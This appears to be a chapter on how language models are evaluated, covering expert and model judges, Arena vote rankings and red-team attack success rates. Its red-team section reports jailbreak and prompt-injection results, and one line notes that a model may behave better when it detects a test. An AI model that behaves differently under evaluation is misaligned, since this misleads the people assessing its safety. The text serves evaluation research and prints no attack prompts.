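EuroExec had no lay judges, so it doesn't show how much the judges' expertise helped. The choice of questions probably helped too. Experts had to rewrite any question on which a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met more than 60% of the checklist items, and this kept the scores away from the maximum.

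The experts could also recognise work much better than the models'. For 33 questions, the question writers also wrote answers, and other experts graded these blind alongside the models' answers. The human answers met the study's pass mark 92.4% of the time, and Fable 5's met it 39.4% of the time. That comparison favours the humans, because they had also written the checklists. Better evidence comes from the preference rankings, in which the human answer came first 74% of the time.

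A professional qualification doesn't guarantee agreement with other judges. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three certified examiners were among 29 raters of essays for the Thai bar exam. They ranked 22nd, 24th and 27th by average correlation with the other raters, while Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model, ranked second. But this measure favours raters who resemble the majority, so models that rate essays in similar ways can outrank an examiner without being more accurate.

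### Model judges

Few evaluators can pay for 4,000 hours of expert work, so many use a language model as the judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, a rate that *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes as similar to the agreement between two people. But a judge with high agreement can still have important weaknesses. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that percentage agreement barely distinguished the judges it tested. The judges tended to approve answers in unclear cases, and they detected completely wrong answers better than partly wrong ones.

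This leniency can push scores towards the maximum. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Native speakers and two model judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, rated each answer's clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The model judges' scores were close to the maximum and, relative to the average in each group, varied only about a quarter as much as the human scores.

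A very consistent judge can detect a small gap between models even when its scores fall in a narrow range. The model judges' average scores put the three models in roughly the same order as the human scores did, and some of the human variation may have been noise, as with Norman's digital scale. But in direct comparisons, people preferred Qwen3 to Sarvam-M, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. The two model judges' ratings correlated at about 0.40 with each other and only 0.13 with the human ratings. The human raters weren't clinicians, so this disagreement doesn't show which ratings were medically correct.

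Model judges can also exaggerate differences. When Arnal and colleagues had DeepSeek v4-Pro repeat the experts' assessments, it kept the models in the same order but widened the gap in average marks between first and last from 1.10 points to 1.82. Its rankings agreed with an individual expert's better than two experts' rankings agreed with each other (Kendall's τ of 0.47 against 0.34). The researchers attribute this to the exaggerated scores. However, τ depends only on order, so exaggerating the scores can't raise it by itself. DeepSeek's marks may just be less erratic than a single expert's.

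*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result. Fifteen counselling experts and four model judges rated the same simulated Japanese-language counselling sessions. In some sessions, GPT-4-turbo played the counsellor with minimal instructions. In others, it followed a structured procedure that required two reflections on what the client had said before each question. The table gives the average scores for overall quality, out of 5.

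| Judge | Minimal instructions | Structured procedure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | +0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | +0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | −0.47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | −0.47 |

GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 reversed the experts' order, and Opus 4.8 rated the versions almost equally. The models' explanations often praised a respectful tone, clear structure and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts criticised shallow responses to emotion. The exact gaps are uncertain because each version had only six sessions and agreement between individual experts was poor. But the experts' preference for the structured version was significant, and running the same model judges again would mostly have reproduced the models' own preferences.

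Judges may also favour their own answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises research showing that models recognise and prefer text they wrote, and later work that links this preference to how familiar the text is. If familiarity is the cause, choosing a judge from another company may not fully remove the bias, because models from different companies can write alike. But in the Indian health study, Sarvam-M, which was both a judge and a contestant, preferred Qwen3's answers to its own.

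### Judging a stronger model

A judge that is weaker than the models it tests can rank them in reverse order of ability. Dorner and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no questions when the judge grades against its own answers and the models correctly answer every question that the judge gets right.

For example, suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets those 80 right and 15 more. A agrees with the judge on 95 questions, the 80 that both get right and the 15 that both get wrong. B agrees on only 85. Because the judge marks answers wrong when they differ from its own, it gives A 95% and B 85%, although their true scores are 85% and 95%.

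Real models don't fit these assumptions perfectly. When Dorner and colleagues ranked ten leading models using answers from Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of MMLU, the order changed a great deal but didn't fully reverse. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) reports a better result for mathematics. All the large judges it tested consistently picked the better of two models, and judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so for more than 90% of pairs. A judge can get many single answers wrong and still pick the better model if one is much better than the other.

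Errors also become harder to spot as models improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve 4,444 problems and check one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. The models were much less likely to reject a wrong solution when it came from a stronger model.

A judge's mistakes can create a difference between models' scores as well as hide one. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of their correct answers. If the second model's wrong answers are more convincing, so that the judge accepts 50% of them but only 20% of the first model's, the second model will score 74% and the first 62%.

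A judge can become less accurate as the models it evaluates improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from weaker models, which solved 17–26% of a set of mathematics problems, and tested them on answers from stronger models, which solved 42–50%. Each test pair contained one right and one wrong answer from the same model. The judges' accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the stronger models' answers. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers were up to 7.6 points more accurate on them.

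### When checking is easier than solving

A judge doesn't always need to be as capable as the model it evaluates, because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. For example, multiplying two large primes to check a factorisation is trivial, but finding the factors can be extremely hard. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) notes that this advantage depends on the kind of error. A false claim is easy to detect if it breaks a rule of syntax or arithmetic, contradicts a cited source or a formal specification, or concerns a fact easy to look up. A bad business strategy or a subtly wrong diagnosis may meet none of these conditions.

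Experiments on difficult mathematics give the idea some support. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three leading models wrote solutions and then checked their own steps. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. But a checker could match the second share by approving every step, so the result shows that the models caught some of their own errors, not that they caught most of them.

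Being able to solve a problem still seems to help a judge. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue in *JudgeBench* that more sophisticated answers need stronger judges. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that Tan and colleagues found a strong correlation between solving problems and judging answers, but that other researchers think the two abilities don't necessarily go together.

Problem difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that a checker's own ability made little difference on easy problems, steadily improved its checking on medium ones, and helped on hard ones only above a certain level. They also found that checkers rejected more correct solutions as problems got harder. On a hard test, a weak judge may therefore reject the correct answers that would distinguish the stronger model from the weaker one.

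Developers can also train a model to make its answers easier to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work by Kirchner and colleagues (2024), who repeatedly trained models to write solutions that a small checker could evaluate. But an evaluator who compares existing models usually has to judge the answers as they are.

### Reference answers, rubrics and human labels

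A reference answer gives the judge knowledge that it may lack, which is why even a very small model could match written answers to a key almost perfectly in the mathematics experiment by Chandak and colleagues. The judge still has to compare meanings. On 32 EuroExec questions, Arnal and colleagues scored each model's answers with ROUGE, which measures how much their wording overlaps with an expert's answer. Five of the six models scored between 0.41 and 0.43, although the experts' average marks for those models ranged from 3.30 to 4.15.

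Where no single answer is right, a rubric can direct the judge to particular qualities. In the counselling study, when the four model judges rated partnership, empathy or how well the counsellor drew out the client's own reasons for change, they all agreed with the experts that the structured sessions were better. GPT-5.5, which had rated the other sessions higher for overall quality, gave the structured sessions 4.00 for partnership and the others 2.61. Specific questions also help people agree. In EuroExec, the correlation between two experts' results was 0.52 for the checklist and 0.29 for the average marks.

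A judge with a rubric may still lack the skill to apply it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites evidence that models often follow their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions. It also argues that a model's weakness at a task still matters when it judges that task, even if judging is easier than doing the task. A checklist can also miss good ideas that its author didn't think of.

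Human labels on a small sample can correct a model judge's average error. Suppose a judge approves 70% of a model's 10,000 answers. Experts check 500 of them and find the judge's approval rate on those is 6 points too high, so the corrected score is 64%. The evaluator has to repeat this for each model, because the judge may approve too many of one model's answers and too few of another's. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead uses the judge's rates of true and false approvals to estimate the score, and can let those rates vary between groups of answers.

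These corrections save only a limited amount of expert work. If the judge's verdicts have a correlation of ρ with the experts', *n* expert labels combined with unlimited verdicts from the judge are worth at most *n* / (1 − ρ²) expert labels alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can't exceed 2*n* when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, so the 500 expert labels would be worth at most 1,000. In their experiments, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

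The labels also have to come from people who can recognise a good answer. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a few human ratings to estimate how features such as length shift a model judge's scores away from people's, and then corrects the scores. This brought six model judges closer to human raters. But the method corrects only the differences between the judge and the raters, so if both prefer a confident wrong answer, the preference will remain.

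## Arena rankings built from users' votes

In an arena, the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, a free website that the research group LMSYS opened in April 2023. The site was later called LMArena and is now a company called Arena, which had collected more than five million votes by February 2026.

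### From a prompt to a rank

A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models without seeing their names. The visitor can continue the conversation or vote for the first answer, the second answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking includes only votes cast before the names are revealed.

Simple win rates would penalise a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model one score and predicts the result of any pairing from the gap between two scores:

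P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning, a 100-point lead gives the higher-scoring model a 64% chance, and a 400-point lead gives it 91%, or odds of ten to one. A program searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. As in item response theory, the scale has no natural zero. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site fixed the scale by setting one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114.

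Each score has a confidence interval. Since November 2025, Arena has shown each model's position by score next to a "rank spread", the range of ranks that the intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. If the top two models had scores of 1465 and 1460, each with a margin of five points, their intervals would overlap and either could be first. The rule is cautious, because overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equal (see the section on sample size).

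### A 5-point gap and a 105-point gap

In November 2025, LMArena added a leaderboard for expert prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares this leaderboard with the general one, using data from 1 December 2025.

| Leaderboard | Grok 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Leader's expected win rate | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts | 1465 | 1460 | 50.7% | 38,000 |
| Expert prompts | 1440 | 1545 | 64.7% | 90 |

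The vote counts are for 80% power, exclude ties and assume users compare the two models directly. In practice, much of the evidence about a pair comes from votes comparing each with other models. If Grok and Opus were compared only with shared opponents of about their own strength, each would need roughly 76,000 votes to establish the 5-point gap.

This pair is an extreme example. Of the 139 models LMArena compared, the version of Opus 4.5 that doesn't reason before answering gained the most on expert prompts, scoring 85 points higher on them than on general prompts. The version that reasons gained only about 52 points. The median reasoning model gained 15 points, and the median non-reasoning model lost 9.

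Expert prompts can also narrow the gap between two models' scores. If a reasoning model trailed a non-reasoning one by 24 points on the general leaderboard, those median shifts would leave them tied on the expert leaderboard. The 105-point gap therefore shows that the general leaderboard hid a large difference between one pair of models, but it doesn't show that the expert leaderboard separates more pairs overall.

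### What expert prompts change

LMArena describes the prompts as the hardest ones "from expert users", while its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a method for identifying "expert-level prompts from real users". People vote on their own prompts, so selecting harder ones probably also raises the average skill of the voters, although a student can paste in a difficult exam question without being able to judge the answers. The mix of subjects may change as well, and a model that is strong in one specialist field could gain from that alone.

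Chiang and colleagues ran two small tests that help separate these effects. In one, GPT-4 Turbo judged answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to 30 prompts on each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, 66.7% on writing poetry and 53.3% on recommending films. The judge was the same throughout, so the prompts alone can make a large difference to the win rate.

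The other test used different judges for the same prompts and answers. Two graduate students re-judged a sample of users' battles (comparisons between two models), checking facts with a search engine. Users had preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B 81.2% of the time, while the graduate students preferred it 86.9% and 89.4% of the time. On the arena's scale, the gap between the models would be about 250 points with the users' votes and 330 to 370 with the students'.

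Both effects seem to be real, but these tests used much older models and can't show how much each contributed to the gap between Grok and Opus. Measuring that would take an experiment in which experts and ordinary users judged the same answers to both kinds of prompt.

*Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes a leaderboard for hard prompts. A language model checked over a million prompts against seven criteria, such as specificity and the need for problem-solving. About a fifth met at least six and counted as hard. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was roughly level with an early GPT-4 across all English prompts but fell well behind on the hard ones. The people who wrote the hard prompts also cast the votes, so their skill may explain part of that drop.

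### Easy prompts, ties and pooled votes

Pooling easy and hard prompts can make a large lead almost disappear. Suppose two models are equally good on 95% of prompts, and one leads by 105 rating points on the other 5%. The stronger model's overall win rate is 50.7%, a lead of only about 5 rating points.

Many arena prompts are too easy to reveal a difference between weak and strong models. Li, Chiang and Dunlap found that first-time users often just typed a greeting such as "hello". Limiting how often the most common prompts could count removed about 8.6% of all votes.

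Ties also pull scores together. Suppose a model wins 64.7% of the decisive votes against another, a lead of 105 points. If 35% of all votes are ties and each counts as half a win, its overall result is 59.6% and its lead shrinks to about 67 points. The random error in the lead shrinks by about the same proportion, so counting ties this way is hardly worse at detecting the difference than dropping them. With either method, ties make the difference harder to detect because they don't show which model is better.

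A tie is weak evidence that two models are equally capable. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed three sets of arena votes in which 30–40% of battles were ties. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts that GPT-4.1 rated easiest, but hardly less likely between models with very different scores. When the researchers stopped adjusting scores after ties, predictions of later votes improved by 0.5–3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system. The gain is small, but it suggests that many ties reflect the prompt rather than the models.

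Opposite strengths can also cancel out in pooled votes. For example, a model that is better at code can get the same overall score as one that is better at fiction. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* describes a system that predicts a separate set of Bradley-Terry scores for each prompt. In January 2025, a router that used these predictions to choose a model for each prompt took first place on Chatbot Arena, so a single overall score had left out differences large enough to be useful.

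The language of the votes may also affect how well a ranking separates models. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, fitted separate rankings to subsets of 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models. The scores were much further apart when the votes were divided by language, but not when they were divided by task. Some of that spread is probably noise, because a group needed only 50 votes to get its own ranking, and the researchers evaluated the rankings on the same votes they had used to fit them.

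Moondra and colleagues also report that Arena's top 50 models were within 50 points of each other in May 2026, and call such models statistically indistinguishable. They give the first model a 53% chance of beating the fiftieth, but they used *e* instead of 10 in the win-probability formula. The correct figure is 57%, a small advantage that an arena can easily detect, since about 380 decisive votes could distinguish it from an even split.

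First place can still be fragile. Huang and colleagues found that removing just 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, chosen for their influence on the ranking, could change the top model. Removing the same number at random would rarely do so. The result mainly shows how close the leading models were. Rankings from MT-Bench, which used expert judges and carefully designed prompts, were much harder to change this way.

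### Adjusting scores for style

Arena adjusts for style by adding differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry fit, which then predicts each vote from the gap in scores plus an estimated effect of style. The adjusted scores estimate how often each model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

Suppose a model with longer answers wins 57% of votes, a lead of 50 rating points. If the fit attributes 30 of those points to length, the adjusted lead is 20 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 52.9%. Detecting that lead takes about 2,400 decisive votes instead of 380. If the weaker model writes the longer answers, the adjustment widens the gap.

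The adjustment can also remove real differences in quality. A longer answer may be better because it includes an important warning, and the fit can't separate the warning's effect on votes from the effect of length. No single weight for style is therefore correct, and a buyer who cares about presentation may prefer the unadjusted ranking. The scores for Grok 4.1 and Opus 4.5 include the style adjustment on both leaderboards, so a simple preference for longer or more heavily formatted answers is unlikely to explain the 105-point gap.

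### Votes between versions of one model

A single score per model assumes that the same gap always means the same odds. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They added a multiplier, *k*, to the usual formula:

log-odds that A beats B = *k* × (score of A − score of B)

The multiplier *k* was set to 1 for unrelated models. It was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A *k* of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, or 70% to 76%. As an example of two sizes from the same generation, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, although their results against other models implied only 60.3%.

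Bakshi and colleagues suggest that when two models are near-copies, users judge them on the few details that differ. When the models are unrelated, votes may depend more on taste, such as a liking for a formal tone. Consistent with this, votes tended to be more decisive between models whose answers had similar wording. The researchers can't rule out that the pattern comes from different groups of voters. The estimate for versions falls to 1.19 when ties count as half wins.

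Similar models also tie more often, with ties making up 44% of votes between versions of one model and 35% between unrelated models. Even so, direct votes are an efficient way to compare versions. If the scores imply a win rate of 55%, detecting the difference would take about 780 decisive votes, or 1,200 votes in all if 35% are ties. With the multiplier of 1.37, it would take about 420 decisive votes, or 750 in all if 44% are ties.

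Correcting the scores for this effect barely changes the ranking, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The average model's score moved by 2.2 points, and none moved by more than 8. No model's rank changed by more than three places, and no two related models swapped order. Direct votes between a company's new and old versions are a better measure of improvement than the gap between their scores, which will probably understate the difference.

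### Private testing and unequal sampling

An arena can also separate models clearly but still put them in the wrong order. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million battles and 243 models, and found that some companies could test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

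Publishing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality, because the highest score is usually partly luck. Suppose a company tests 50 equally good versions of a model and each gets 3,000 votes. If 35% of the votes are ties, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, and the highest of the 50 will typically be 11 or 12 points too high. That is enough to reverse the order of two models 5 points apart, but makes little difference to a gap of 105 points.

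LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives almost the same estimate, 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and adds that the bias fades as new votes arrive. LMArena rejects a claim that private testing can add over 100 points, because that figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. It also argues that choosing the best version is useful when the versions really differ. That is true if "best" means most liked by arena users, but a company that repeatedly selects for their votes may end up with a model that is no better at anything else.

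Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed models from OpenAI and Google up to ten times as often as those from some smaller developers. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A model with a tenth as many votes has a confidence interval about three times as wide, so models shown less often are harder to separate from those ranked near them.

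More arena data may also help a company train its models to do well in the arena. When the researchers raised the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of prompts from the arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would agree. The objection is fair, but the result still makes an advantage in the arena plausible.

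The dispute over sampling is partly about what counts as an open model. LMArena says open models accounted for 40.9% of its data, not 8.8%. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately from those with only downloadable weights, and their two estimates add up to 38.6%.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to AI companies.

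Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several private versions of a model. It marks a model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, and it commits Arena to publishing a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models no longer appeared in battles, although the official list had only 47. Arena says it reweights votes so that unequal sampling doesn't bias the scores, but reweighting can't replace missing votes, so a model that users rarely see will still have a wide confidence interval.

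### The case for arenas

Unlike fixed benchmarks, arenas receive a continuous supply of new prompts, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by memorising the test (LMSYS, 2024). Companies can still learn what arena users usually ask, but they can't know the exact prompts in advance.

Bradley-Terry scores also have no ceiling, so a better model can still score above the current leader. In practice, the voters' skill and easy prompts limit how far ahead it can get.

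Users' judgments of which answer is better also seem more stable over time than their judgments of whether an answer is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million arena votes on models that had not changed. In 14 pairs of models that users judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Across all the pairs, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Users apparently became harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. But the extra "both are bad" votes replaced decisive ones, so the same number of votes provided less information about the ranking.

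User preference may be exactly the right measure for a company choosing a general chatbot. The votes are less useful for work that people rarely bring to an arena. In the early data that Chiang and colleagues describe, the average prompt had 95 tokens and the average conversation had 1.3 turns. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found that arena scores reflect only some of the skills that benchmarks measure, partly because users seldom ask for work on long documents. A company that needs a model to review long contracts would learn more from a few hundred votes by lawyers on that task than from millions of votes on other tasks.

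## Red-team tests

In a red-team test, attackers try to make a model do something it should refuse to do. The attackers may be people, programs or other language models. They work from a list of goals, each a forbidden request or action, and make one or more attempts at each goal. A judge then decides which responses count as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the "attack success rate" is the share of goals the attackers achieved, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

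A safer model should have a lower attack success rate. But the rate also depends on the attackers' skill, the number of attempts and the judge, and any of these can give two very different models similar rates.

### The attacker's skill

Suppose the odds of breaking a safer model are always a fifth of the odds of breaking a less safe one, whoever attacks.

| Attacker | Success against the less safe model | Success against the safer model | Gap (points) |
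|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 1% | 0.2% | 0.8 |
| Middling | 70% | 31.8% | 38.2 |
| Very strong | 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.4 |

The gap between the models is the same in every row, but it shows up only with the middling attacker. An attack, like a test item, is most informative about models that it breaks only some of the time.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target model in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. For most targets, the attack success rate followed an S-shaped curve and fell rapidly once the target's general ability exceeded the attacker's. If that pattern holds, a red team whose skill stays fixed will get near-zero success rates against each new generation of models and learn little about which of them is safest.

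Four early Llama models were exceptions to this pattern, resisting attacks far better than their capability would predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found almost no relationship between capability and robustness in data from human attackers, and attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much effort developers put into them.

The same institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of forbidden request, for every system they had tested. A pass/fail score would therefore give all those systems the same result. But breaking one system took 10 minutes of expert time, while breaking another, released six months later, took over 7 hours.

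Time to success can show a difference that the success rate doesn't. But it's a rough measure because it depends on the attackers' experience, their luck and what others have already published. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the 7-hour attack required a new one. Luck alone probably doesn't explain a 40-fold gap, but an evaluator would need results from several independent teams to trust a twofold gap.

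### How many attempts count

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to two models, one that gives way on 5% of attempts and one that gives way on 1%.

| Attempts per goal | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
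| 500 | nearly 100% | 99% |

The gap peaks at 54 points, at about 40 attempts. By 500 attempts it has almost disappeared, although each attempt is still five times as likely to succeed against the first model. With a single attempt, the ratio is the same, but successes are so rare that a small test could easily miss the difference.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the opposite rule and counts a goal only if every attempt succeeds. It studies attacks that work reliably, and the rule separates models well on those attacks. If attempts succeed 99% of the time against one model and 95% against another, the chance of fifty successes in a row is 61% for the first and 8% for the second. The same rule would give both models in the table scores near zero after only two attempts.

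Real attempts don't follow the formula closely, because some goals are much easier than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had a 4.7% chance, the success rate would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. Presumably, in many of the cases where a hundred attempts failed, the attack had very little chance of working.

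A one-attempt success rate can therefore misrank two models' resistance to an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose each attempt against one model has a 5% chance of success, whatever the goal, while every attempt against another succeeds for 8% of goals and fails for the rest. The second model looks worse after one attempt, but after fifty the success rate is 92% against the first and still 8% against the second.

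Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, observed a similar reversal between two attack methods. One method was behind on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini but ahead by the fifteenth. They model how success rates vary across goals and find that, when the number of attempts *N* is large, the share of goals still unbroken shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). A small α means many goals are almost immune. Using 100 attempts per goal, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under two points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline.

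The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that one kind of attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. An evaluator who used only the coding environment could not have distinguished Opus 4.6 from a model that resists the attack everywhere.

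### How much a failed attack proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a failed attack should change an evaluator's mind. Let q₁ be the chance that the attack succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. The evidence from one failure is then

|log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|

Evidence is measured in bits, and each bit in favour of safety doubles the odds that the model is safe. Suppose an attack breaks an unsafe model with probability q₁ = 0.9 and a safe one with probability q₀ = 0.1. A safe model is then nine times as likely as an unsafe one to withstand the attack, so a failed attack gives 3.17 bits. If q₀ is also 0.9, a failed attack gives no evidence, because it is equally likely in either case. If q₀ is 0.85, five independent failed attacks give 2.92 bits in total, less than a single failure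 of the first attack. Reporting only that an attack breaks 90% of unsafe models would hide these differences.

Kaur's formula covers only failures. By the same reasoning, a success provides log₂(q₁/q₀) bits of evidence against safety. A large value from Kaur's formula doesn't guarantee that a test is useful.

| Attack | q₁ | q₀ | Bits from a failure | Bits from a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 3.3 |
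| Discriminating | 90% | 10% | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Very strong | 99.9% | 99% | 3.3 | 0.01 |

A weak attack nearly always fails, and a very strong one nearly always succeeds. The opposite result would be strong evidence in either case, but the evaluator will almost certainly see the expected result, which provides about a hundredth of a bit of information.

The rates in these examples are illustrative. To use the formula, an evaluator must estimate q₁ on a model known to be unsafe and q₀ on a model known to be acceptable, which is harder to find. Kaur also warns that a model may behave better when it detects a test, which would make a failed attack weaker evidence than the formula implies.

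### Why 520 clean results can mean little

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 items. A model that responds harmfully to one request in a thousand will probably pass all 520, since the chance of that is 0.999^520, or 59.4%.

The result is also weak evidence about whether the model is twice as safe as that. A model with a harm rate of one in two thousand would pass all 520 about 77% of the time, only 1.3 times as often as a model with a rate of one in a thousand, or 0.38 bits in Kaur's units. If an evaluator tested both models, there would be a 46% chance that neither produced a harmful response and they tied at zero.

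With 520 clean results, we can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. The test would need about 3,000 requests to have less than a 5% chance of passing a model with a harm rate of one in a thousand.

Clean results are much more informative about common harms. A model that responds harmfully to one request in a hundred would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time. Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. But comparing two models is harder than setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate. With 520 requests per model, a test has only about a 23% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. Raising that chance to 80% would take nearly 3,700 requests per model.

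A recent browser test has the same limits. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is 2.3%. That is a good result, but another model could also score zero and be several times easier or harder to break. In Gray Swan's more general test, which allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8, so that test could still show an improvement.

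These calculations all assume that trials are independent. Many safety benchmarks contain groups of requests built from one template, and this reduces precision just as shared passages do in DROP. If the 520 requests came in groups of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would carry about as much information as 153 independent requests.

Kaur counts a hundred attempts by one expert as a single trial if each attempt is informed by the last. A second trial means starting again with a different attacker or random seed and no shared knowledge. Counting every attempt separately would greatly exaggerate the evidence for safety. A single campaign can still provide strong evidence if its success rate differs sharply between safe and unsafe models. If it succeeds 90% of the time against the less safe model and 10% against the safer one, its failure provides as much evidence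 as about 4,400 clean responses on a benchmark where the two models' harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

Their example of the first problem comes from Yangsibo Huang and others, who reported that their attack method succeeded on 89% of goals, compared with 31% for an older method. The new method generated 392 responses per goal and picked the most promising one, while the older method generated only one. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed, so the two figures don't show which method works better per attempt.

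When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under most settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings made responses more varied. The same mismatch would arise if one company reported its model's success rate after one attempt and another reported its model's rate after a hundred.

The second problem can arise when the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on different models (see the section on the skill of the judge). In the paper's example, attacks actually succeed on 50% of goals for each of two models, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's responses, but the observed success rates are 60% and 46%.

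Changing the judge has reversed the ranking of two real models. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, the success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with a ChatGPT judge.

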